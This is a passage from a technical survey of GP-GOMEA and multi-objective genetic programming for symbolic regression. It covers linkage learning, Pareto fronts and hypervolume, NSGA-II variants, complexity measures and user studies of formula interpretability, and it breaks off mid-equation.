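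In this approach, a formula with 31 nodes may need up to 60 error calculations per generation instead of one, so 20 generations take about as much work as 1,200 generations of standard genetic programming. The 2026 thesis *GP-GOMEA with GPU-Based Fitness Evaluations* runs these calculations on graphics processors, which allows orders of magnitude more of them in the same time. It reports gains on four standard benchmarks, particularly with larger datasets and populations.

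The other drawback is that Virgolin and colleagues' version has no mutation. A symbol can reach position 6 of a tree only from position 6 of another tree, so if no tree has it there at the start, it will never appear there. A small population may therefore lack necessary parts, and it also gives unreliable estimates of linkage, but a large one uses up the available time in a few generations.

### Interleaved runs

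Virgolin and colleagues run several searches side by side, each with twice the population of the one before, so that users don't have to choose a population size. A search performs one generation each time the next smaller search completes g generations, with g usually between 4 and 8. Suppose g is 4 and the smallest search has 64 trees. When it has completed 64 generations, the search with 128 trees has completed 16, the one with 256 has completed four, and the one with 512 has completed one.

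The program stops a search if all its formulas have become identical, or if a search with a larger population has found a better formula. It saves the best formula from each stopped search. At the end it tests the saved formulas on validation data, which it did not use for fitting, and returns the one with the lowest error. This gives some protection against formulas that have fitted noise.

### Does the learned linkage help?

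Virgolin and colleagues tested GP-GOMEA on ten real datasets, each with 308 to 4,999 examples and 5 to 57 input variables. The tasks included predicting the strength of concrete, the noise of an airfoil and the resistance of a yacht's hull. They measured error as 100·(1 − R²).

One experiment tested whether the linkage matters by comparing three versions of GP-GOMEA that differed only in how they formed the linked sets. One used corrected mutual information, another used the uncorrected values, and a control merged positions at random. Each version had 30 runs per dataset, with 2,000 trees and 20 generations. Corrected linkage gave significantly lower errors than uncorrected linkage on eight datasets in training and seven in testing. It beat random linkage on all ten datasets in training and nine in testing. Uncorrected linkage did about as well as random linkage, so learning the linkage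 gave almost no benefit without the correction.

The differences between the linkage methods were modest. On the airfoil data, the median test error was 31.8 with corrected linkage, 34.8 with uncorrected linkage and 34.0 with random linkage. On the Boston housing data, random linkage had the lowest error at 22.5, compared with 23.0 for uncorrected linkage and 24.0 for corrected linkage.

Linkage had a clearer effect on how often separate runs found the same formula. Virgolin and colleagues split the yacht data into training and test sets in five ways and performed 100 runs on each split. They counted mathematically equivalent formulas, such as x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₁, as the same. With 2,000 trees, an average of 39% of the runs with learned linkage ended with a formula that at least one other run also found, compared with 12% for random linkage. With 4,000 trees, the shares were 46% and 17%.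 On one split, up to a quarter of all runs with learned linkage ended with the same formula, while no formula appeared in more than six of the 100 runs with random linkage.

Agreement between runs matters for interpretation because a formula that changes with every run is a weak basis for conclusions about the data. But agreement does not prove that the formula is right, since the runs may all get stuck at the same imperfect answer. The test also covers only one small dataset.

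In 2026, Koch and colleagues reported results that cast doubt on the bias correction, and partly on linkage learning itself. They used five real datasets, templates of 31 and 127 nodes, and ten million evaluations per run, about ten times as many as in Virgolin and colleagues' test. Corrected and uncorrected linkage did not differ significantly over all settings. The correction helped early in a run, but the initial bias fades as the population evolves, and continuing to correct for it may then do harm. Both versions ranked above random linkage overall, though not clearly in every setting.

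Koch and colleagues blame inactive nodes for the weak results. In their four-tree example, positions 1 and 2 have the strongest linkage, yet position 2 affects the output of only one formula, x₀ + x₁. Selection does not act on inactive nodes, so their symbols are noise. They therefore give all inactive nodes the same label before calculating the entropies. The mutual information between the root and the left child then rises from 0.5 to 1 bit, while that between the two children falls from 1 to 0.31 bits. The program now links the root with its left child first, which makes sense because every operator in the population uses that child.

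They also tried a measure that involves no learning. It depends only on d, the number of steps between two nodes in the template:

S(i, j) = 1 − d(i, j) / (1 + d_max)

where d_max is the longest distance in the template. For a height of 2, d_max is 4, so a node and its parent score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, while two leaves on opposite sides score 0.2. This measure gave the best training accuracy of all, followed by mutual information with labeled inactive nodes. With either one, GP-GOMEA needed only half the evaluations to overtake the accuracy that the older measures reached with the full budget.

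The linkage that the program learned with labeled inactive nodes closely resembled the distances in the template. On these five problems, the useful linkage was between neighboring nodes, which the template shows before the search begins. Subtree crossover also moves neighboring nodes together, which suggests that much of GP-GOMEA's strength comes from optimal mixing, which tests each change immediately and undoes the bad ones. Koch and colleagues did not test that separately. They add that learning linkage could still be worthwhile on problems where distant parts of a formula depend on each other.

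### Comparisons with standard genetic programming and decision trees

Virgolin and colleagues also compared GP-GOMEA with standard genetic programming, which used subtree crossover and mutation. Every run had 1,000 seconds, so the time GP-GOMEA spends on learning linkage and calculating errors counted against it. For each size limit (15, 31 and 63 nodes), they tried a fixed population of 1,000 and three schedules of interleaved runs.

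GP-GOMEA's advantage over standard genetic programming depended on the limit placed on the latter's trees. When those trees could be no taller than the template, GP-GOMEA had significantly lower errors in 143 of 160 comparisons with limits of 15 and 31 nodes, and significantly higher errors in none. When they could take any shape with no more nodes than the template, GP-GOMEA's advantage was small, with 87 wins, 65 losses and 88 draws in 240 comparisons.

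The template is therefore a handicap, because it excludes tall, lopsided trees that are sometimes the best use of a small number of nodes. GP-GOMEA's better search slightly more than compensates for this. Virgolin and colleagues call learning linkage without a fixed template an open problem that could be very rewarding to solve.

The schedule of the interleaved runs also affected the results. With g = 4, the results were mixed. Standard genetic programming reached populations about three times as large as GP-GOMEA's because its generations are much faster, and Virgolin and colleagues describe its success there as random search that uses a lot of computation. With g = 8, the larger populations started later, and GP-GOMEA did better.

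The comparison also included a method called random desired operator, which uses the intermediate outputs of a formula to decide what to insert. It normally finds very accurate but large formulas. Under these size limits, it performed worse than GP-GOMEA in almost every case.

Decision trees, another common choice for readable models, make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a value exceeds a threshold. Virgolin and colleagues compared them with GP-GOMEA on ten datasets, tuning the settings of the decision trees but not those of GP-GOMEA. At 15 nodes, each method won on five datasets. At 31 nodes, GP-GOMEA won on seven and the decision trees on three. The sizes are hard to compare, though, because the decision trees could be up to six questions deep and so have as many as 127 nodes.

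Some of the gaps between decision trees and formulas were large. The median test error for the heating needs of buildings was 0.33 for decision trees and 2.00 for 31-node formulas, while for airfoil noise it was 30.8 for decision trees and 24.9 for the formulas. The formulas could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and a smooth form of division, so they produce smooth curves, while decision trees produce steps, and neither shape suits every dataset.

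### Conditions and operators with three inputs

An if-then-else operator lets a formula have steps as well. It takes three inputs: a condition, the value to return if the condition is true, and the value to return if it is false. In *Improving the efficiency of GP-GOMEA for higher-arity operators*, Schlender, Malafaia and colleagues (2024) added this operator along with comparisons and the Boolean operators AND, OR and NOT, which work with true and false instead of numbers. They have medical uses in mind, where a formula might treat patients differently depending on some characteristic. The program rejects any change that puts a number where a condition belongs, or a condition where arithmetic needs a number.

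Adding a single three-input operator to the operator set enlarges the whole template. At height 4, it grows from 31 nodes to (3⁵ − 1)/(3 − 1) = 121. A formula that uses only two-input operators can use at most 31 of these nodes, and the rest are inactive.

Schlender and colleagues added two steps after optimal mixing to search this larger template more efficiently. The first, subtree inheritance, takes each active operator in a formula and looks for another formula that uses the same operator anywhere in its tree. It copies the entire subtree below that operator if it fits, and undoes the change if the error rises. This lets a good part move to a new position, which optimal mixing alone cannot do. The second, greedy child selection, uses inactive nodes. It tests alternatives to an operator's leftmost children as inputs and keeps the best. For example, a division operator with three children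 has six possible ordered pairs of inputs.

Schlender and colleagues tested these steps on 22 equations from physics and on 72 problems with a jump, which they made by joining two equations with a variable that switches between them. Every version had five million evaluations per run. The steps significantly improved accuracy with sets of 11, 15 or 22 operators, especially with three-input templates, but made no significant difference with sets of four or nine. Letting additions and multiplications take three inputs helped when the template was one level too shallow for the true equation, because a + b + c then needs one level instead of two. All of the problems were artificial, and the comparison did not include standard genetic programming.

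### Better constants

The original GP-GOMEA never changes its random constants, so it has to build any missing value by arithmetic. Writing 2.3 as 1.2 × 2.0 − 0.1, for example, uses five of the 31 nodes.

*Coefficient Mutation in the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression* (Virgolin and Bosman, 2022) added small random changes to the constants in formulas. The program replaces a constant c with a draw from a normal distribution with mean c and standard deviation τ·|c|. With τ = 0.1, a constant of 5 typically moves by about 0.5. The program keeps the new values only if the error does not rise, and it divides τ by ten whenever five generations pass without a better formula. On problems where the mutation made a difference, the number of attempts mattered most. One attempt per formula in each generation was too few, and the best results came from one attempt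 after every mixing step.

Virgolin and Bosman then tried to recover known equations from the SRBench data. On data without noise, GP-GOMEA with coefficient mutation and a template of height 4 found the true equation about 10% more often than a version with no mutation and a template of height 6. On noisy data, mutation made recovery much less reliable. The formulas fitted about equally well but differed from the true ones. Flexible constants make it easier for a wrong formula to match noisy data, so a formula that predicts a system well may not show how the system works.

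Random changes also become less likely to help as a constant approaches its best value. Koch, Alderliesten and Bosman, in *Simultaneous Model-Based Evolution of Constants and Expression Structure in GP-GOMEA*, therefore use the whole population to guide the search for constants. Each formula has a list of ten numbers, and a leaf can refer to any of them. The program fits a normal distribution to the numbers in use among the top 35% of formulas and draws new values from it. It alternates these steps with ordinary mixing, so that the form of the formula and its constants improve together.

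On six noise-free test formulas, such as sin(πx + e), this method reached a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ in almost all runs when the program could restart stalled searches. Searches with fixed constants or coefficient mutation reached that error less often. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is biased toward the new method, because a search with fixed constants can only combine them into new values, and coefficient mutation changes constants at random.

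### Formulas built from several templates

When a formula repeats a pattern many times, a single template has to store every copy. Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA*, divide a formula among several small templates. Each template can call only those before it, which rules out endless loops, and the last one gives the output. A template can act as a function with two inputs, a and b.

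One test formula is the eight-term sum sin(x₁ + x₀) + sin(x₂ + x₀) + … + sin(x₈ + x₀). Written out in full, it has 39 nodes, too many for the 31-node template. In the modular form, one template can hold f(a, b) = sin(a + b), which takes four nodes. The main formula is then f(x₁, x₀) + … + f(x₈, x₀), which takes exactly 31 nodes for its eight calls, 16 inputs and seven plus signs.

Harrison and colleagues compared a modular version, which uses four templates of height 4, with a single template of height 7, which has 255 nodes, on five artificial formulas with repeated patterns. The modular version often recovered two of the five formulas but had much more trouble with the other three. The single template hardly recovered any. The modular version was also faster per formula, partly because it has 243 linked sets to try instead of 508.

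In the hard cases, the search tended to converge on a wrong term that fitted the data almost as well as the right one. Once that term had spread through the population, the parts needed to build the right one were gone.

Harrison and colleagues conclude that part of the gain comes from the extra space, not only from reuse. On the sum of eight sines, two templates of height 4 have enough room for the formula, but their average R² was only 0.68. Four such templates reached 0.87, and the single template of height 7 reached 0.82. If reuse were the main advantage, two templates should have done better.

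The advantage was smaller on five real datasets, where four templates of height 4 were on average about as accurate as a single template of height 6. The best formulas called other templates about four or five times, but on average reused only one to three of those parts and used fewer than one as a function with different inputs. Most calls only made the formula taller than one template allows. This helps accuracy but does not make the formula easier to read, and a short modular formula can be very long when written out in full.

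One formula for predicting daily bicycle rentals contained the term sin(2.62), a constant that could be a single node. The standard version of GP-GOMEA does not reward removing such extra nodes. *A Better Multi-Objective GP-GOMEA* (Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) examines a version that makes size a second objective alongside accuracy.

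## Trading accuracy against size

Shortening a formula usually makes it less accurate, so a search for short, accurate formulas has no single best result. A size penalty produces one answer by fixing, before the search begins, how much extra error to accept for each node removed. Multi-objective genetic programming instead looks for a range of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and the user chooses one afterwards.

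### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

One formula dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Suppose a search has produced the six formulas below. The error is 1 − R².

| Size | Error | Formula that dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | none |
| 3 | 0.40 | none |
| 5 | 0.50 | the 3-node formula |
| 7 | 0.10 | none |
| 11 | 0.12 | the 7-node formula |
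| 15 | 0.08 | none |

The Pareto front consists of the four formulas that no other formula dominates. It includes the 1-node formula, despite its very high error, because no other formula is as short.

Hypervolume turns a whole front into one number, so that researchers can compare the fronts of different searches. With two objectives, it is the area that the front dominates, up to a reference point that stands for a very poor formula. If the reference point has 20 nodes and an error of 1, the area consists of four rectangles:

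2·0.10 + 4·0.60 + 8·0.90 + 5·0.92 = 14.4

In each product, the first number is the distance in nodes to the next formula on the front, or to the reference point for the last formula, and the second is 1 minus the error. Dividing by the total area of 20 gives a hypervolume of 0.72. The hypervolume would be 0.60 without the 7-node formula and 0.715 without the 15-node formula.

A more distant reference point favors searches that find long, accurate formulas. Here the 7-node formula adds 24 times as much area as the 15-node one. With a reference point at 100 nodes, it would add only 1.4 times as much, because the 15-node formula's small gain in accuracy would count over another 80 nodes.

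### How NSGA-II ranks a population

The usual algorithm for this kind of search is NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II). In *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022) surveyed five years of papers on multi-objective genetic programming and found that about 70% used NSGA-II, either as the main method or as a baseline.

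NSGA-II sorts a population into layers. The Pareto front gets rank 1. The algorithm then sets those formulas aside, finds the front of the remaining ones, gives it rank 2, and so on. In the example, the 5-node and 11-node formulas have rank 2, since neither dominates the other.

Within each layer, the algorithm prefers isolated formulas, which it identifies by their crowding distance. For each objective, it takes the gap between a formula's two neighbors, divides it by the range of the layer, and adds up the results. For the 3-node and 7-node formulas on the front, this gives:

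(7 − 1)/14 + (0.90 − 0.10)/0.82 = 1.40

(15 − 3)/14 + (0.40 − 0.08)/0.82 = 1.25

The two formulas at the ends get an infinite distance, so they are always safe.

In each generation, NSGA-II picks parents by tournament, comparing ranks first and crowding distances if the ranks are equal. It then combines the current population with the children and fills the next population with rank 1, then rank 2, and so on until a rank no longer fits. Crowding distance decides which members of that rank survive. If there were room for only three formulas in the example, NSGA-II would drop the 7-node one, although it adds more to the hypervolume than any other. Crowding distance keeps the front spread out, but it doesn't measure how good a compromise each formula is.

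### Why small formulas take over

NSGA-II often works poorly when formula size is one of the objectives. Liu and colleagues ran it 30 times on the airfoil noise data with a population of 500 formulas. Small formulas soon filled most of the population. Single-node formulas always made up more than 30% of it, and formulas with more than 20 nodes hardly ever appeared.

The ranking is part of the cause. Identical formulas do not dominate each other, so every copy of a rank-1 formula also has rank 1. Good one-node formulas are also easy to find because there are only a few variables to try. They can multiply long before the search has built anything larger and better.

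These copies do harm because they seldom lead to better formulas. To show this, Liu and colleagues ran ordinary single-objective searches with various size limits, which gave them accurate formulas of many sizes. They used these formulas as parents and counted how often a child was more accurate than 90% of all the collected formulas. Larger parents produced such children much more often, in both mutation and crossover. In crossover, only the size of the parent that received the new subtree mattered. This makes sense because a one-node parent loses its only node, so the child inherits nothing from it. Liu and colleagues call the ability to produce accurate children "evolvability" and the takeover by formulas that lack it "evolvability degeneration".

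Their remedy, evoNSGA-II, limits how many formulas of each size can survive. In every generation, it groups children by their parent's size and calculates the share of each group that is more accurate than the median of the current population. It estimates this share for missing sizes from the nearest sizes on either side, then scales the shares into quotas that add up to the population size. For example, if only three sizes existed, with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, a population of 1,000 would have quotas of 100, 300 and 600. evoNSGA-II then goes through the formulas in order of rank and skips any whose size quota is full. If places are left at the end, it resets the counts and starts again from rank 1.

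Liu and colleagues compared evoNSGA-II with seven other multi-objective methods on ten datasets, with 30 runs each. On the training data, evoNSGA-II's hypervolume was significantly higher in 64 of the 70 comparisons and lower in one. On the test data, it was higher in 50 and lower in one. On the airfoil dataset, its average training hypervolume was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for NSGA-II, out of a maximum of 1.21.

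A much simpler remedy did nearly as well as evoNSGA-II. One of the seven competitors was NSGA-II modified only to give duplicate formulas the worst possible rank. It reached 0.78 on the airfoil data. On the test data, evoNSGA-II beat it on only two datasets, lost on one and tied on seven. With each method's best settings and a population of 5,000, evoNSGA-II had a clearer lead on the training data, winning on six datasets and tying on four.

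The extra hypervolume may also be of limited use to people who want to read the formulas. On the airfoil data, evoNSGA-II stood out mainly for reliably finding accurate formulas with more than about 30 nodes, and Virgolin and colleagues began to struggle to read formulas at roughly that size. Between about 10 and 20 nodes, the two versions of NSGA-II sometimes found better formulas than evoNSGA-II did. evoNSGA-II's only defense against bloat is a limit of 100 nodes, so if bloated formulas have the most successful children, they receive the largest quotas.

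### Optimizing accuracy alone and recording the front

GP-GOMEA has no ranking step, so with two objectives it needs a new rule for which changes to keep during optimal mixing. *Multi-modal multi-objective model-based genetic programming* (Sijben, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2022) introduced the first multi-objective version. This version divides the population into groups of formulas with similar objective values and learns linkage separately in each. The groups at the two ends of the front each optimize one objective. In the middle groups, the algorithm keeps a change if the new formula dominates the old one, has the same objective values, or can be added to an archive of the best formulas found so far.

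Harrison and colleagues adapted this method to modular GP-GOMEA, with four templates per formula and five groups. They compared it with a search that optimizes only R². The accuracy-only search also archived every non-dominated combination of size and accuracy it found, but the archive did not affect the search. They ran each method ten times, for up to three hours per run, on five real datasets. The table gives the average hypervolume on a scale from 0 to 1.

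| Method | Airfoil | Bicycle rentals | Concrete | Dow Chemical | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives, original groups | 0.696 | 0.839 | 0.794 | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| Two objectives, balanced groups | 0.814 | 0.889 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.900 |
| Accuracy only | 0.820 | 0.893 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| Two objectives, balanced groups, duplicates mutated | 0.819 | 0.892 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.897 |
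| Accuracy only, duplicates mutated | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.905 |

The original two-objective version performed far worse than the accuracy-only search, partly because of how it formed its groups. After only two generations, a large share of the population was in the group that minimizes size, and the most accurate formula could end up in a middle group, where the program was not selecting mainly for accuracy. Harrison and colleagues therefore gave the top fifth of the population on each objective its own group and divided the rest equally. This closed most of the gap, but the accuracy-only search was still significantly better on two datasets, even when each group was as large as that search's whole population.

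They then mutated formulas that had the same objective values as another formula. This helped the accuracy-only search more, because that search is more likely to settle on one formula too early. With this change, the accuracy-only search won significantly on all five datasets.

The accuracy-only search can produce a better range of formula sizes than the two-objective search, mainly because its first formulas are small. They grow as the search improves them, and the archive records the best formula at each size along the way. In the two-objective search, the group that minimizes size has almost nothing to improve, because the first population already contains formulas of one node, the smallest possible size. This search also has to form groups in each generation and learn 20 linkage trees, one for each template in each group. It progressed about as much per generation as the accuracy-only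 search, but less per hour.

The scoring may also have contributed. Harrison and colleagues divided sizes by the largest size in any of the experiments, which gives a lot of weight to accuracy, as a distant reference point does.

Optimizing a second objective directly is worthwhile when the initial population scores badly on it and improving accuracy does not improve it too. Harrison and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately artificial goal, including as many cosines as possible. The two-objective search scored much better than the accuracy-only search, for example 0.843 against 0.325 on the bicycle data. For more realistic goals, such as a low maximum error or small linear scaling terms, the accuracy-only search was usually better. They also report that, given more than three hours, a two-objective search can find smaller formulas of similar accuracy. They recommend starting with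 the accuracy-only search and an archive.

This advice depends on the archive. *Evolving Simple Symbolic Regression Models by Multi-objective Genetic Programming* reports that an adapted NSGA-II produced simpler formulas than a single-objective algorithm, as one would expect if the single-objective algorithm returns only its most accurate formula. PySR already works much as Harrison and colleagues recommend, since it records the most accurate formula at each size. Liu and colleagues tested evoNSGA-II against seven methods, all multi-objective, so their results do not show whether it would beat an accuracy-only search with an archive.

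Harrison and colleagues also tried to encourage formulas to reuse parts by not counting repeated operators toward the size. This significantly raised the hypervolume on four of five artificial problems with repeated patterns, but the average number of reused parts increased on only one.

### Several formulas of similar quality

Even among formulas of the same size, the one with the lowest error may not be the most useful. The data may be noisy, several formulas may fit almost equally well, and an expert may have good reasons to reject the most accurate one. Sijben and colleagues therefore search for pairs of formulas. Each formula is a complete model and, unlike the templates in modular GP-GOMEA, does not call the other. The program can copy one formula whole or copy linked nodes from both.

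The search minimizes two kinds of error. The first, E, is the sum of the two formulas' mean squared errors. The second, the diversified error D, counts only the better prediction at each data point:

D = average of min((t₁(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², (t₂(xⱼ) − yⱼ)²)

where t₁ and t₂ are the formulas. Suppose there are four data points. In one pair, both formulas have a squared error of 1 everywhere, so E = 2 and D = 1. In another pair, the first formula has squared errors of 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the second has 4, 4, 0 and 0. Then E = 4 and D = 0. Neither pair dominates the other, so both can be on the front. D does not reward a formula for being different and wrong, because a bad prediction never lowers the minimum.

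In the pair with the lowest D on the yacht data, one formula fitted well when the Froude number, which relates a yacht's speed to gravity, was above 0.38, and the other fitted well when it was below. Experiments have shown that a yacht's resistance rises steeply above roughly this value, so the search had found a physically meaningful boundary.

On the Boston housing data, the best formula had a mean squared error of 26.56. Another, with an error of 27.55, included a neighborhood's access to highways. Sijben and colleagues suggest that an investor who knows about a planned highway might prefer the second formula, (x₈ + 668.0)/(x₁₂ + x₁₀), where x₈ is the highway index. But raising the index by 10 raises the predicted price by only about 1.5%. Like any formula fitted to such data, it also describes which neighborhoods are expensive, and building a new highway may not affect prices in the same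 way.

With templates of height 4, the method had a higher training hypervolume than NSGA-II on all three datasets tested. On the Boston test data, however, the median hypervolume was zero for both methods, so a typical run found no pair close to the best known ones. A low D helps only if the user has another way to choose between the two formulas, such as the Froude number, because nobody knows which prediction is better before the true answer is available. Sijben and colleagues had not yet tested the method with users.

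### Choosing one formula from a front

A person can choose a formula by comparing those on the Pareto front, as doctors might with a set of survival models, but a program needs a rule for choosing.

One option is to set an error tolerance and take the smallest formula that meets it. In the first example, a tolerance of 0.15 gives the 7-node formula. This works well if the user knows how much error is acceptable, for instance from the known accuracy of the measuring instrument.

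Another option is to choose the formula at the knee, the point where the front bends most sharply. One way to find it is to rescale both objectives to run from 0 to 1, draw a straight line between the two ends of the front, and take the formula farthest below the line. This also selects the 7-node formula, which is 0.39 from the line, compared with 0.33 for the 3-node formula. The method needs no tolerance, but its result depends on where the front ends.

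PySR uses a score that measures how much the logarithm of the loss drops for each added unit of complexity. Tan and colleagues write it as

scoreⱼ = −ln(lossⱼ / lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

where j − 1 is the next simpler formula on the front. Because the score uses a ratio of losses, it does not depend on the units of the error. For the first example it gives:

| Size | Error | Score |
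|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The 3-node formula has the highest score, but its error is four times that of the 7-node formula. The score tends to be highest for the first big improvement over a very poor formula, even if much better ones follow. PySR's introductory example shows the same problem. The data come from 2.5382·cos x₃ + x₀² − 0.5, and the search finds this exact formula, which gets an infinite score. If the search had stopped just before that, x₀·x₀ would have scored highest, with a loss of 3.44, ahead of an 8-node formula that includes the cosine and has a loss of 0.25.

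For this reason, according to PySR's *API Reference*, PySR by default picks the formula with the highest score only from those whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest loss. In the first example the loss limit is 0.12, which rules out the 3-node formula, so PySR selects the 7-node one.

The default rule can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the search also finds a 19-node formula that fits the noise and has an error of 0.05. The limit then drops to 0.075, no other formula meets it, and PySR selects the 19-node formula.

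A ratio can also exaggerate differences between very small losses. Tan and colleagues looked for the formula that a small language model follows when it multiplies two three-digit numbers. The front included x₀·x₁, but x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)) scored better. For most inputs, the extra term changes x₀ by less than 0.1. They interpret such terms as signs of small systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. Someone who saw only the selected formula could easily miss that the model had mostly learned to multiply.

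Validation data protect against fitted noise, which the other rules cannot detect from training errors alone. *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression* (Kommenda, Beham and colleagues, 2021) recommends setting some data aside and choosing the formula that is most accurate on them. On one front in the paper, the largest formulas had the lowest training errors, but their errors on new data were higher than those from always predicting the average. Validation does not favor short formulas when several are about equally accurate, so it makes sense to combine it with a tolerance. The final accuracy estimate then needs a third set of data, because the formula was chosen for its accuracy on the validation data.

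### Other measures of complexity

All these methods depend on how the program measures complexity. Counting nodes is fast, but Kommenda and colleagues point out that it can contradict intuition. By this measure, e^(sin √x) is simpler than 7x² + 3x + 5. The table compares five measures on these two formulas, counting the three-term sum as one addition.

| Measure | e^(sin √x) | 7x² + 3x + 5 |
|---|---|---|
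| Node count | 4 | 9 |
| Visitation length | 10 | 23 |
| Node count with sine and exponential as 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Recursive complexity | 65,536 | 17 |
| Order of nonlinearity, x from 0 to 1, 5% tolerance | 1 | 1 |

Visitation length is the sum of the node counts of all the subtrees in a formula. It favors shallow formulas over deeply nested ones (*Online Diversity Control in Symbolic Regression*, 2019). For example, (a + b) + (c + d) and ((a + b) + c) + d both have seven nodes, but their visitation lengths are 17 and 19. Visitation length doesn't account for which operators a formula uses.

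Weighted node counts account for which operators an expression uses, but not for how they are nested. If sine and the exponential each have a weight of 3, together they add 6 to the count in both e^(sin √x) and sin x + e^x. Users can forbid nesting separately. In PySR, for example, they can ban any cosine inside a sine.

Kommenda and colleagues' recursive complexity measure penalizes nesting heavily. A constant counts as 1 and a variable as 2. Addition sums the values of its parts, while multiplication adds 1 to each part before multiplying them. A square or square root squares the value of its argument, and a sine, exponential or logarithm raises 2 to the power of that value. The printed definition differs slightly, but these rules give the published results. In e^(sin √x), the value rises from 2 to 4, then to 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The polynomial's three terms count as 10, 6 and 1.

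They tested this measure as the second objective in NSGA-II on nine problems, with 50 runs each, and looked at the most accurate formula on each front. Most differences in accuracy were not significant. The recursive measure did best on a sum of products of ten variables, with a normalized test error of 0.30 compared with 0.56 for node count. It did badly on a problem whose true formula is complicated, with an error of 5.5 compared with 0.05 for node count. Its formulas were longer on every problem, averaging between 47 and 86 nodes, while those from node count averaged between 21 and 61. A search that avoids nested functions may need many more simple terms to fit the same curve.

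Order of nonlinearity measures the shape of a formula's output and ignores how the formula is written. Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog (2009), in *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure*, introduced it to find models that are smoother and extrapolate better. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) defines it as the lowest degree d for which some polynomial p of that degree satisfies

average of (h(x) − p(x))² ≤ ε · Var(h)

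where h is the function, Var(h) is its variance and ε is the tolerance. This can separate formulas of equal size. If every input is either −1 or 1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has order 1 and x₁·x₂·x₃ has order 3, though both have five nodes. With such inputs the order is an exact property of the function, because every square equals 1.

With continuous inputs, the order depends on the tolerance and on the range of the data. For x between 0 and 1, a straight line explains about 97% of the variation in 7x² + 3x + 5, so at a tolerance of 5% its order is 1. Between −1 and 1, a straight line explains only about 41%, so the order is 2. Kommenda and colleagues add that the measure takes a lot of computing time.

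A measure that improves predictions may still be a poor guide to how readable a formula is. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) objects that it is unclear how order of nonlinearity helps anyone understand a model, and that the exact rules of another measure meant to improve on size seem arbitrary. The table supports the first objection. Between 0 and 1, e^(sin √x) is nearly a straight line, so it has the same order as the polynomial, although most people would probably find the polynomial much easier to follow.

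## Whether people can understand the evolved formulas

Short formulas are usually easier to understand than long ones, but in the largest survey on the subject, functions such as sines made formulas harder to follow than extra length did. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* reports that the field has no agreed measure of interpretability. A direct way to test whether people understand a formula is to ask them questions about it and check their answers.

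### A survey of 334 people

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, recruited 334 people by emailing university departments and research groups and posting on Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas, for a total of 2,672 answers.

Four of the questions tested simulatability, the ability to work out a model's output. In one example, people had to choose which of four numbers was closest to the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. The other four questions tested decomposability, the ability to understand a model part by part, which here meant saying how the output behaves as one variable changes. For 5·√(sin(x − 3.14)), with x between −1 and 1, people had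 to say whether the function is bounded and whether it always has a value. It is bounded, but it has no value for about half of the range, where the sine is negative.

People also rated their confidence in each answer. Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by four properties of the formulas and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. The score of each group was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, as a percentage. They then fitted a linear formula to these scores:

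score = 79.1 − 0.2·ℓ − 0.5·n_o − 3.4·n_f − 4.5·n_c

Here ℓ is the number of nodes and n_o is the number of operations. n_f is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and n_c is the number of times one of these acts directly on the result of another. Adding "+ x₃" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and one operation. Putting a sine around a variable lowers it by 4.1 points, and putting a second sine around the first lowers it by another 8.6.

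The fit is rough, with an R² of about 0.5 and an average error of 26% on held-out data, so a difference of a few points between two formulas means very little. The fit also treats both kinds of question as equally good measures of understanding, and there were too few respondents to fit separate formulas for beginners and experts.

### The survey result as a search objective

Virgolin and colleagues then used this score instead of size as the second objective in NSGA-II. They ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 datasets and compared formulas from the same relative position on the two Pareto fronts. Near the accurate end of the fronts, the survey-based search had significantly lower test errors on nine datasets. They suggest that the survey-based score keeps the population more diverse because it combines four properties, so fewer formulas dominate each other and more survive.

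On one synthetic problem, the typical formula from the middle of the size-based front had only three nodes but lost 12.6 points on the survey score, presumably because it nested one function inside another. The corresponding formula from the survey-based search had five nodes, lost 2.0 points and was more accurate.

The benefit was less clear on the airfoil noise data. Among the more accurate formulas, the survey-based search reduced the typical test error from 0.586 to 0.519, on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1. But its formulas had 13 nodes instead of five and were harder to understand by the survey score, losing 5.5 points instead of 2.3. Virgolin and colleagues also judged for themselves how readable the evolved formulas were, without a second group of readers.

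### Learning one user's preferences during the search

Whether a person understands a formula depends on their background and experience, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so a formula that suits the average respondent may not suit a particular doctor or engineer. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, therefore built a system that learns from one user while the search is running. It repeatedly shows the user two formulas, and the user clicks on the one they find more interpretable.

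These choices train a small neural network that gives each formula an interpretability score ψ. The network receives six numbers: the four kinds of count from the survey, the number of constants and the number of different variables. After each choice, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = l·(ψ₁ − ψ₂)

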